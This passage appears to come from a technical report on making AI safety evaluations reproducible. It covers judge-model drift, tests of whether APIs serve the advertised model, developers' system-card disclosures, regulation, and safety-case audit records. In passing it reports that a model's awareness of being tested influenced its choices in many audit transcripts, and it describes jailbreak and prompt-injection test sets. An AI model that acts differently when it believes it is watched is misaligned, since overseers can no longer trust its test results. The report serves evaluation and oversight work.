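Anchors can also leak, because every rescoring sends them to the judge's provider. If the labels are public, a later judge may have trained on them, so testers should keep the labels private. Testers can also hold back some anchors, which the judge scores once at the start and again only when testers have reason to suspect a change.

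An anchor set needs new items over time, because models produce new kinds of answers and people's standards shift. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one way to do this for a judge that rates explanations of recommendations. At least three people label a fresh sample every week, and the judge passes if its agreement with the panel falls within the range of the human raters. The judge passed every week of a large trial, but the reviewers kept finding kinds of failure that the agreement score didn't show.

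New anchors can reveal only changes that happen after testers add them, because earlier versions of the judge are no longer available to score them. Testers should therefore keep the old anchors when adding new ones and score both sets on the same day.

### Is it still the same model?

Other tests need no labels and are meant to check whether an interface still serves the same model. They work on both the tested model and a judge. Rerunning an ordinary benchmark is a poor way to detect a change of model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that models with compressed weights score almost the same as the originals.

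Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the outputs themselves. They took about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from an interface and from a trusted copy of the model. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where the text matched:

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average between two answers from the interface, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one of each. If the interface serves the same model as the trusted copy, $D$ should be close to zero. In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of open models at a median rate of 77.4%. By this test, 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) were serving something different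 from Meta's released weights in summer 2024.

Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed judge, but answers saved earlier from the same interface can serve as the reference instead. Not every method can use saved answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that, according to *DiFR* (2025), needs a local copy of the model and that copy's internal scores. The test was the best of three at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts, but none of the three could reliably detect mild (8-bit) compression in two of the three models.

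Token probabilities allow much cheaper checks. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and some interfaces return the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the letter "x" as the whole prompt and requests a single token in response. The method averages the logarithm of each token's probability over repeated requests and measures how far the averages move between two periods.

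They tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. They scored each method by the chance that an altered version shows a bigger difference than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146.

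The team then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is somewhat reassuring for people who use OpenAI's models as judges. But to avoid false alarms they flagged only large shifts, so they could have missed smaller changes. Two of the providers they contacted replied but declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

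Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. For the rest, they look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. Five such prompts, sent three times each, were enough for a score of 0.9.

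In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. The provider had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Changes can also be accidental. According to the same paper, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

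### Resellers and substituted models

The risk is greater when a tester reaches a model through a reseller, because the reseller can save money by serving a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers.

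They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to special prompts. Eleven appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. One service's GPT-4o mini, for example, most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In a check with known models, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model. Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%.

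Safety scores also differed. Under one attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 on JailbreakBench, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. The resellers may have added a hidden prompt, a filter or different settings. But LLMmap had identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a tester who relied on LLMmap's fingerprint alone would have reported a much safer model than the one Google serves. Gao and colleagues' test flagged all three on these prompts, so running both tests can help.

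The newest audit method relies on the fact that models asked to pick a number or colour at random favour some options over others, and that these biases differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes an audit that asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the frequency of each answer with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. The paper tests all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the decisions were right, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048.

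| Test | Requests per check | Changes to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Compression, watermarks | 77.4% detected (median) |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | 10 | Small changes to the weights | Score of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | 15 | Small changes to the weights | Score of 0.9 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | A different model | Over 99.5% of decisions right |

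The last result looks best partly because a completely different model is easier to detect than a slightly altered one.

Harmless changes can trigger any of these tests. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but asked for a particular answer style or format, their method flagged DeepSeek's model in at least 99% of audits. An alarm means that the outputs have changed, but the tester still has to find out why. A dishonest provider could also recognise the odd test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Anchors are harder to single out because they look like any other answer the judge scores.

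A tester using a hosted judge can run the cheap identity tests every day and the anchors before each safety test or after an alarm. One step of further training can set off the most sensitive identity tests without changing any of the 200 verdicts, in which case the tester can note the alarm and carry on. If the verdicts have changed, the tester should have the current judge rescore the stored answers from earlier tests before comparing rates.

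## What do developers disclose, and what do rules require?

Outsiders can check a judge for drift only if they know which judge a developer used. They usually depend on the developer's system card or model card, a safety report that describes how the company tested a model before release. The reports below differ widely in how much they disclose about outside tests, judges and software.

| Developer, model and date | Versions of outside tests, judges and software | Changes since the last report | Older models rerun |
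|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Dates one outside attack set | Dated change log, and a note on retired tests | Yes, possibly using later versions of them |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Version numbers for several capability benchmarks | Itemised for one safety test, "routine evaluation updates" for another | Yes, on many tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | None for its safety scores | Warns that results aren't directly comparable with earlier cards | Apparently, since it gives scores as changes from an earlier model |
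| xAI, Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026 | None in its introduction, which does give the tested mode | None in its introduction | Not stated in its introduction |
| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | None, as it describes safety tests without scores | None | No |

Meta has released newer models since Llama 4, so its row shows only what it disclosed in early 2025.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) has the clearest account of a changed test, in which an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model and tries to make it help with a cyberattack. Anthropic improved the isolation of the test environment, removed two tasks that broke as a result, added seven, switched to a newer judge for detecting cheating, and settled on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on three older models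 alongside the new one.

Readers therefore know they can compare the four models' scores with each other, and not with scores from earlier cards. But the list of changes doesn't name the old or new judge, so nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much switching judges changed the scores.

Anthropic says only that older models' results on its main test of harmful requests differ from those in previous cards "due to routine evaluation updates". The new model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests, and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. That gap is only 1.67 points, so comparing either figure with one from an older card requires knowing how much the updates changed the scores.

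The same test shows why the exact system prompt matters too. With a near-final version of the prompt Anthropic planned to use on its website, the new model's rate of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Even a small difference between the near-final and final prompts could therefore matter for a claim about the product.

Anthropic's card gives version numbers for several capability benchmarks, such as DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and CursorBench 3.2.0. Anthropic's own safety tests mostly have names without version numbers. One likely reason is that outside groups publish the capability benchmarks and need version numbers to keep their rankings consistent, while a private test has no outside users who would ask for one.

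ExploitGym is a test with 869 real software vulnerabilities. The model has to write an attack that captures a secret code, and a judge then checks whether the attack used the intended vulnerability. In Anthropic's runs, the judge is always the model being tested. This is unusual, and it means that each model's score comes from a different judge, which may have a different error rate. The effect is probably limited because the judge sees only attacks that captured the secret, so it can only remove successes, though it could remove more from one model than from another.

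Anthropic also corrects its cards after publication. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 was published on 9 June and had a changelog two days later. One entry corrects the effort level that gave the model's best result on a business simulation, from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who tried to repeat that result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced both models on 9 November. Three days later, the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticised the new models' card for confusing wording and incomplete results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. It counted transcripts that a judge scored 6 or higher on a scale of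 1 to 10. Readers would need the full distribution of scores to see how much the increase depends on that cutoff.

Google DeepMind's short model cards disclose less. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) warns that the company has improved its evaluations and that results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It gives safety scores only as changes from a previous model. If a card reports that violations fell by 2 percentage points, a reader can't tell whether they fell from 3% to 1% or from 30% to 28%, so the figure can't support a claim that violations are below a fixed limit. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also gives increases and decreases, and refers readers to an earlier card for the evaluation approach.

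Google DeepMind says it may update its model cards from time to time, for example to include new evaluations. Its index page, *Model cards*, gives one date and one link for each model, so the same link may lead to different versions of a card over time. Anyone who relies on a card should save a copy and record the date.

Google DeepMind says full results are in its longer safety reports, which the cards summarise. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on outside testing, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and deliberate underperformance. It is a better starting point than the card for checking claims about severe risks.

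xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) makes clear which configuration it covers. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents together, and xAI tested the single agent unless it says otherwise. Results for one agent may not apply to a team that can divide up a harmful task. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company tested a "near-final release checkpoint", a saved state of the model from shortly before release. That is an honest description, but it leaves open what changed afterwards. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

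### OpenAI's cards, March to September 2026

OpenAI published several cards in 2026 that can be compared with one another. They disclose many changes and, in some cases, enough numbers to show what the changes did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that scores outside its main safety table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with those inside it, because policies, judges and datasets change. The table includes older models, so readers can compare them with the new one without combining figures from different cards.

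OpenAI took the older models' scores from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it first released. Suppose a model gave safe answers to 90% of the prompts at launch, an update raised this to 94%, and the next model scores 95%. The new model's card would show an improvement of 1 point, although the new model scores 5 points higher than the original release. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers need the snapshot names to know which one the table shows.

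HealthBench shows how large the differences between cards can be. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and a judge grades each answer against criteria written for that conversation. OpenAI reported scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) in March, and again in the GPT-5.6 card in July. These are the scores before any adjustment for length:

| | March card | July card |
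|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, HealthBench | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4, HealthBench | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.2, HealthBench Hard | 42.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.4, HealthBench Hard | 40.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.2, average answer on HealthBench | 2,676 characters | 2,645 characters |
| GPT-5.4, average answer on HealthBench | 3,311 characters | 2,275 characters |

GPT-5.4 was 0.7 points behind GPT-5.2 on HealthBench in March and 5 points behind in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, partly explains the change. It says that OpenAI had updated its HealthBench code and recomputed the scores of previous models, which could explain why GPT-5.2's score fell while the length of its answers hardly changed.

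But GPT-5.4's answers were 31% shorter in July, which new grading code can't explain. OpenAI must have tested a different version of GPT-5.4, or the same version with different settings. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench. Under the formula OpenAI now uses to adjust for length, about 1,000 fewer characters would lower the score by roughly 6 points, which is most of the 6.9-point drop. OpenAI doesn't say in the cards what made the answers shorter, and an outsider can't find out without the snapshot name, the settings and the answers.

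OpenAI also changed the categories in its main safety test, which uses difficult conversations drawn from real use of its products. The GPT-5.5 Instant card merges "harassment" into "hate" to remove overlaps and renames "violence" to "gore". OpenAI says the renaming didn't change the underlying test, so the old "violence" and new "gore" scores are comparable as long as the judge and prompts stayed the same. The old "harassment" and "hate" scores aren't directly comparable with the new "hate" score, and nobody can combine them correctly without knowing how many prompts each category had and which ones overlapped.

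The same card marks which changes from the previous model are statistically significant, using McNemar's test on paired answers. The safe share fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore, which was significant, and from 90.4% to 82.7% for hate, which wasn't. This is the right test, but readers can't check the results because the table gives neither the number of prompts nor the number of answers that flipped. The drop of almost 8 points for hate may not be significant only because there were few prompts.

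The GPT-5.5 Instant card names GPT-4o as the judge for a test of gender stereotypes but doesn't specify the snapshot. An outsider who wanted to repeat the test before the last GPT-4o snapshots shut down in January would have to guess which one OpenAI used and whether it is still available.

OpenAI usually discloses when it replaces a test. In March it replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and it ran two older models on the new test. It also said it would drop two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. In one of them, the monitor and the judge seemed to use different criteria, with the monitor flagging generally suspicious behaviour and the judge counting only one specific failure. OpenAI found this by reading individual cases, which outsiders can't do when they have only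 an average score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI says recent models saturate both tests. That is clearly true of the first, on which GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack. Sol scored 0.910 on the second, so about one attack in eleven still worked. Astra may have done much better, but the main text doesn't give its score, so readers can't compare Astra with earlier models on that test or confirm that the test was no longer useful.

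The Astra card's change log is the best feature of the series. It lists six changes with dates, including the removal of a chart that OpenAI thought confusing, and records that OpenAI ran Astra on new versions of some alignment tests. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test. But neither the log nor the note beside the table gives the old scores or identifies which setting was wrong. Readers who had already cited the original scores would learn that they were faulty, but would need a saved copy of the card to see by how much.

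The card also gives the source, period and size of one outside attack set, along with the number of attempts, which is more detail than it gives for most of OpenAI's internal tests. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its competitions in the first quarter and April of 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card doesn't name the judge that decided whether an attack succeeded.

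A fixed set of attacks can also favour the new model. For another test in the Astra card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that this meant the older models were bound to do badly. To reduce a related problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to create training data. Astra's score on these prompts is more trustworthy than the size of its lead over the older models.

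The most serious gap is in checking forecasts against what happened, which could teach outsiders a lot. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it answer the latest message in a sample of real past conversations, then estimates how often it will break the rules in use. But OpenAI changed its method so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly compare its published GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use. Instead, it compared a new simulation of GPT-5.5 with real use and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. That is encouraging, but it tests the new method after the fact and leaves the published forecasts unchecked. OpenAI says it will prioritize checking its forecasts in future.

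### Reporting standards

Several groups have proposed lists of what a report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to identify the model version they tested, the number of test items and the scoring method. If a language model grades the answers, they should name it, describe any changes they made to it and say how they checked its grades. It also asks for an example item, but not the full set of answers.

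Under STREAM, a developer would need to say more than "we used GPT-4o" to describe a judge adequately. Even if the developer followed the standard, outsiders might be unable to rescore the test, but they would have a much better idea of how far to trust it.

Other formats describe the test more than any particular run. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol and colleagues, 2024) documents a benchmark's purpose, methods, data sources and limitations. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) adds questions about who made an evaluation, how it works and what evidence supports its reliability. Both would help a developer choose a suitable attack set, but the developer would still need to record which judge snapshot scored which answers on which day, because the same document can accompany hundreds of runs.

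NIST's 2026 guidance on automated benchmarks covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can omit a judge's version without breaking a rule.

Compliance is hard to measure. The broadest attempt, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is led by researchers at Stanford and covers much more than test records. It scores companies on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the drop may be due to changes the researchers made to the questions between the two editions.

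### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Some of these disclosures began as promises. According to Fortune (2025), Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments, repeating similar promises from the year before. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune reported that a governance expert called the card "meager" when it appeared weeks later. It also reported that Meta's Llama 4 card was about as short, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. There was no legal penalty for the late, short or missing documents.

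Since then, the European Union and California have introduced binding rules for the most capable models. The main requirements that concern evidence are:

| Rule | Status | Evidence | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Model evaluations, including documented adversarial tests | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Evaluation methods and results, with sample inputs and outputs | The AI Office, and in some cases the public in summary |
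| California's SB 53 | Law | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | The public |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside audits and internal controls | No public rule yet on who sees the evidence |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. Article 55 requires developers to use standardised, up-to-date methods to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and to document their attempts to make those models misbehave.

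The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns these duties into more specific commitments. Companies that sign it agree to make their evaluations rigorous, which includes making them reproducible. Their reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

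Five samples can show what a test looks like and perhaps expose a judge whose verdicts are absurd, but they are too few to confirm a rate. If a judge is wrong about 10% of answers, a random sample of five will contain none of its mistakes 59% of the time. The power to request more samples therefore matters more than the initial five, provided the developer has kept the rest.

The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of their reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

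California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

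SB 53 doesn't require developers to name a judge's version or keep every answer. Developers may remove details from a report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That five-year requirement doesn't cover test transcripts that were never going to be in the report. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, so it also leaves out most of the scores discussed in this section, such as those for hate or health advice.

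In its September card, Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code, and that it engages outside evaluators as part of that framework.

The newest US commitments are voluntary and come from the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI, so the accord covers all five developers in the first table.

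Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check. The controls could be limited to checking who approved a release, or they could include keeping every judge verdict and a log of every change to a test, which an auditor would need to confirm a safety score.

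### Why developers withhold details

The strongest reason to keep test items private is that later models may train on published ones. The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes one set of questions as "uncontaminated" because OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific created it privately and never published it. The set covers the practical obstacles to making biological weapons. Another test in the card uses 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

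Training and test data can also overlap within a company, and outsiders can learn of this only if the company tells them. OpenAI discloses in its March card that its two prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they don't show how well a model would resist new attacks. Without this disclosure, a high score would have looked like much better evidence than it was.

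Some material is also dangerous to disclose. A correct answer to a question about weapons production could help someone produce a weapon, and a working jailbreak remains useful to attackers until the developer fixes it. Judges' verdicts can be sensitive too, because attackers could start from a list of the prompts that succeeded.

User privacy is another reason not to publish the data, especially for OpenAI. Its main safety test uses conversations based on real use, and its forecasts draw on chats from users who let the company use their data to improve its models but did not agree to have it published.

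Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. A detailed description of how testers got the best performance out of a model could help competitors, and a full account of a safeguard could help people get around it. Both SB 53 and the EU code recognise these concerns. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with redactions, which at least show readers that something is missing.

These are good reasons to withhold prompts, answers and some methods, but much weaker reasons to withhold the name of a judge's snapshot, the number of test items, the date of a run, the version of an evaluation library or the scores that a correction replaced. A developer could argue that naming the judge helps others train models to get high scores from it. That might justify withholding the name of a specially trained judge, but not that of a public model such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has already named.

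The more likely obstacle is effort. OpenAI says it is still actively changing its jailbreak test, and a team that changes a test every few weeks may not keep a neat list of versions. Writing "routine evaluation updates" is also easier than measuring what each update did. But developers must already know most of these details to run the tests, so recording them would take little work compared with rerunning several older models, which OpenAI and Anthropic already do. If material has to stay private, a developer can publish a hash of it or let a trusted outsider inspect it.

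## What would a reproducible audit trail for a safety case contain?

A record of names, dates and versions is most useful to outsiders when they can see which conclusions depend on each item. A safety case can show this because it breaks a broad safety conclusion into smaller claims and attaches evidence to them. The case covers only a stated use of the system, so evidence about one model, product or judge may not hold for another.

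### From a broad claim to a test result

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

In their template, the developer lists the easiest ways the model could contribute to an attack, such as helping a non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for these activities and runs the model on them. The most specific claims are about test results, for example that the model scored no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding vulnerabilities.

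Arguments connect these levels. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. A developer who substitutes "the model fails these tasks" for "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" also needs a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

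Goemans and colleagues state the top-level limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably measure frontier AI risk against a numerical limit. A figure such as 2% therefore belongs in a supporting claim near the bottom of the safety case. If a test result exceeds 2%, that claim fails, but this alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI is itself still working towards full safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes its safeguards at each stage from training to public release. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. According to a report in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞,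 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short.

### Where the judge becomes a hidden assumption

The cyber template doesn't depend much on judges because it uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a program can usually check whether the model found a secret code. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects "inability" arguments like the template's to become less central as models grow more capable. Developers will then have to argue that people can't use a model's dangerous abilities to cause unacceptable harm. That requires tests of refusals and filters, and a judge usually scores those.

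An invented example shows how the judge enters the argument:

- **Broad claim:** the model rarely helps people who make dangerous requests.
- **Substituted claim:** under 2% of its answers to such requests are harmful.
- **Evidence:** a judge flagged 12 of 1,000 answers, with one answer per request.

Here the attack set stands in for real misuse, the tested snapshot for the product, and the judge's verdict for harm. One general side-claim that the test conditions are representative would cover all three, but the developer could defend it by discussing only how realistic the prompts are, without mentioning the judge.

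It is safer to make a separate side-claim about the judge, for instance that this version, with this prompt and threshold, catches at least 90% of the harmful answers in this test. A set of human labels supports that claim, and an update to the judge is an obvious defeater.

A safety case can use the same guard model as both the product's filter and the judge of the test. The same errors then affect both steps, so the measured rate of harmful answers could be near zero while the filter misses harmful answers. Developers who filtered training data with Perspective and then graded the model with it had the same problem.

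The two most common notations for safety cases, Claims Arguments Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation, make these dependencies easy to overlook. People describe evidence in ordinary language, and *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) points out that neither notation has a built-in way to trace that description to the artifact. A box in the diagram might read "jailbreak test, January" with no link to a file.

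The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, has artifact entries that can hold a file's location, format and other details. *ACCESS* (2024) uses these details to check engineering artifacts automatically. According to *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), SACM also covers activities and participants, and can mark evidence that counts against a claim.

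In the example, a program could open the verdict file, check its hash, count the flags and mark the claim as unsupported if the upper bound exceeds 2%. SACM is a general format, so the developer still has to decide what to record about an AI test.

### The record, field by field

The last column of this table shows which checks each field supports: recomputing the rate from stored verdicts, rescoring the stored answers, or rerunning the whole test.

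| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Owner and address of the attack set, judge and library | Finding the parts for a rerun |
| Retrieval date | When the tester downloaded each file and called each service | Narrowing down the version for rescoring or rerunning |
| Hash | One for every file, including the results | Confirming that any of the three checks uses the original files |
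| Licence | Whether others may use, keep and share copies | Lawful rescoring or rerunning by an outsider |
| Archived copy | The prompts, and the judge's weights if available | Rescoring with the same judge, rerunning with the same prompts |
| Judge prompt and threshold | The exact text and cutoff | Rescoring |
| Human validation sample | The answers people labelled, every label, the instructions and how the tester chose the answers | Recomputing the judge's error rates, and testing a replacement judge |
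| Model snapshot and settings | Version, system prompt, safeguards, temperature, answer length, attempts per request | Rerunning |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, with the judge's verdict and score | Recomputing from the verdicts, rescoring the answers |
| Code versions | Library, its dependencies and the analysis script | Recomputing with the script, rerunning with the library |
| Known defects | Duplicate prompts, software bugs, kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong | Explaining a mismatch in any of the three |
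| Responsible person | Who accepted the evidence and can withdraw the claim | A decision when a check fails |
| Events that force a review | For example, a judge update or a new model snapshot | Knowing when to repeat which check |

For a hosted judge, the tester should record the date of every verdict, since the provider could update the judge halfway through a test.

The raw outputs also need to include failures. If the judge returned no readable verdict for three of the 1,000 answers and the analysis script counted them as safe, the true number of unsafe answers could be anywhere from the reported 12 to 15. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), excluding unreadable answers instead of counting them as wrong raised a small model's accuracy on exam questions from 51.4% to 57.4%.

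A committee can be responsible, as long as it has the authority to act. 日本時事新聞 reports that at OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group may check the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Someone also has to read providers' emails announcing that they are retiring a model.

### Twelve flagged answers, then thirteen

The flagged rate in the example is 1.2%, but another set of 1,000 similar requests might produce more flags. The developer therefore reports a one-sided 95% upper bound. For $x$ flags among $n$ answers, this is the rate $u$ at which a test would produce $x$ or fewer flags only 5% of the time:

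$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}u^k(1-u)^{n-k}=0.05$$

With 12 flags, $u$ is 1.94%, so the claim of "under 2%" passes. If an update makes the judge flag one more of the same answers, $u$ rises to 2.06% and the claim fails.

The developer also needs to record how it calculated the bound, because some common methods give a different result:

| Method | 12 flags | 13 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, as above | 1.94% | 2.06% |
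| Wilson score | 1.91% | 2.03% |
| Simple normal approximation | 1.77% | 1.89% |

The claim would still hold after the update under the normal approximation, which tends to give bounds that are too low for rare events. A developer could therefore keep the claim by switching methods after seeing the thirteenth flag, without anyone noticing, unless the record included the original analysis script.

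With a full record, the cause is easy to find. The update is on the list of events that require a review, so the responsible person has the new judge rescore the 1,000 stored answers. The hashes confirm that the answers haven't changed. Comparing the old and new verdicts shows that only answer 613 went from safe to harmful. The tested model did not cause the change, because nobody ran it again.

Without the stored answers, the developer would have to rerun the test with the new judge. The number of flags can change by several between runs by chance alone, so the developer couldn't tell whether a result of 13 was due to the update.

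Somebody then has to read answer 613. If it is harmful, the old judge missed it and the claim was too strong. If it is harmless, the developer will want to remove it and return the count to 12. That is fair only if people also read the other 12 flagged answers and check the unflagged ones for harm, because reading only answer 613 can lower the count but never raise it.

The unflagged answers are the bigger problem. Suppose the human validation sample included 200 of the 988 unflagged answers and reviewers found none harmful. At 95% confidence, as many as 13 of the 988 could still be harmful. If all 12 flagged answers were harmful too, the total would be 25, or 2.5% of the test. The original bound of 1.94% therefore applied only to the rate of answers flagged by the judge, and the evidence did not support the same limit for harmful answers.

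People could label every answer in a test of this size, and the claim would then no longer depend on the judge. At one minute per answer, 1,000 answers take about 17 hours. Difficult answers take longer and need more than one reader, but most of the answers are probably plain refusals.

The developer could also use more requests. With 2,000 requests and the same 1.3% flagged, the exact bound falls to 1.80%. The developer needs to choose the number of requests in advance, because adding requests until the bound falls below 2% would make a false pass more likely.

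If the provider has retired the old judge, anyone with the saved verdicts can still recompute the 12 flags and the 1.94%, and a replacement judge or human readers can score the saved answers. But nobody can rerun the old judge on answer 613 to see whether it would pass that answer every time or whether the verdict was borderline. A saved score helps with this. If the threshold was 0.5 and the old judge gave the answer 0.49, the two judges hardly disagree, but a score of 0.03 would suggest a real difference.

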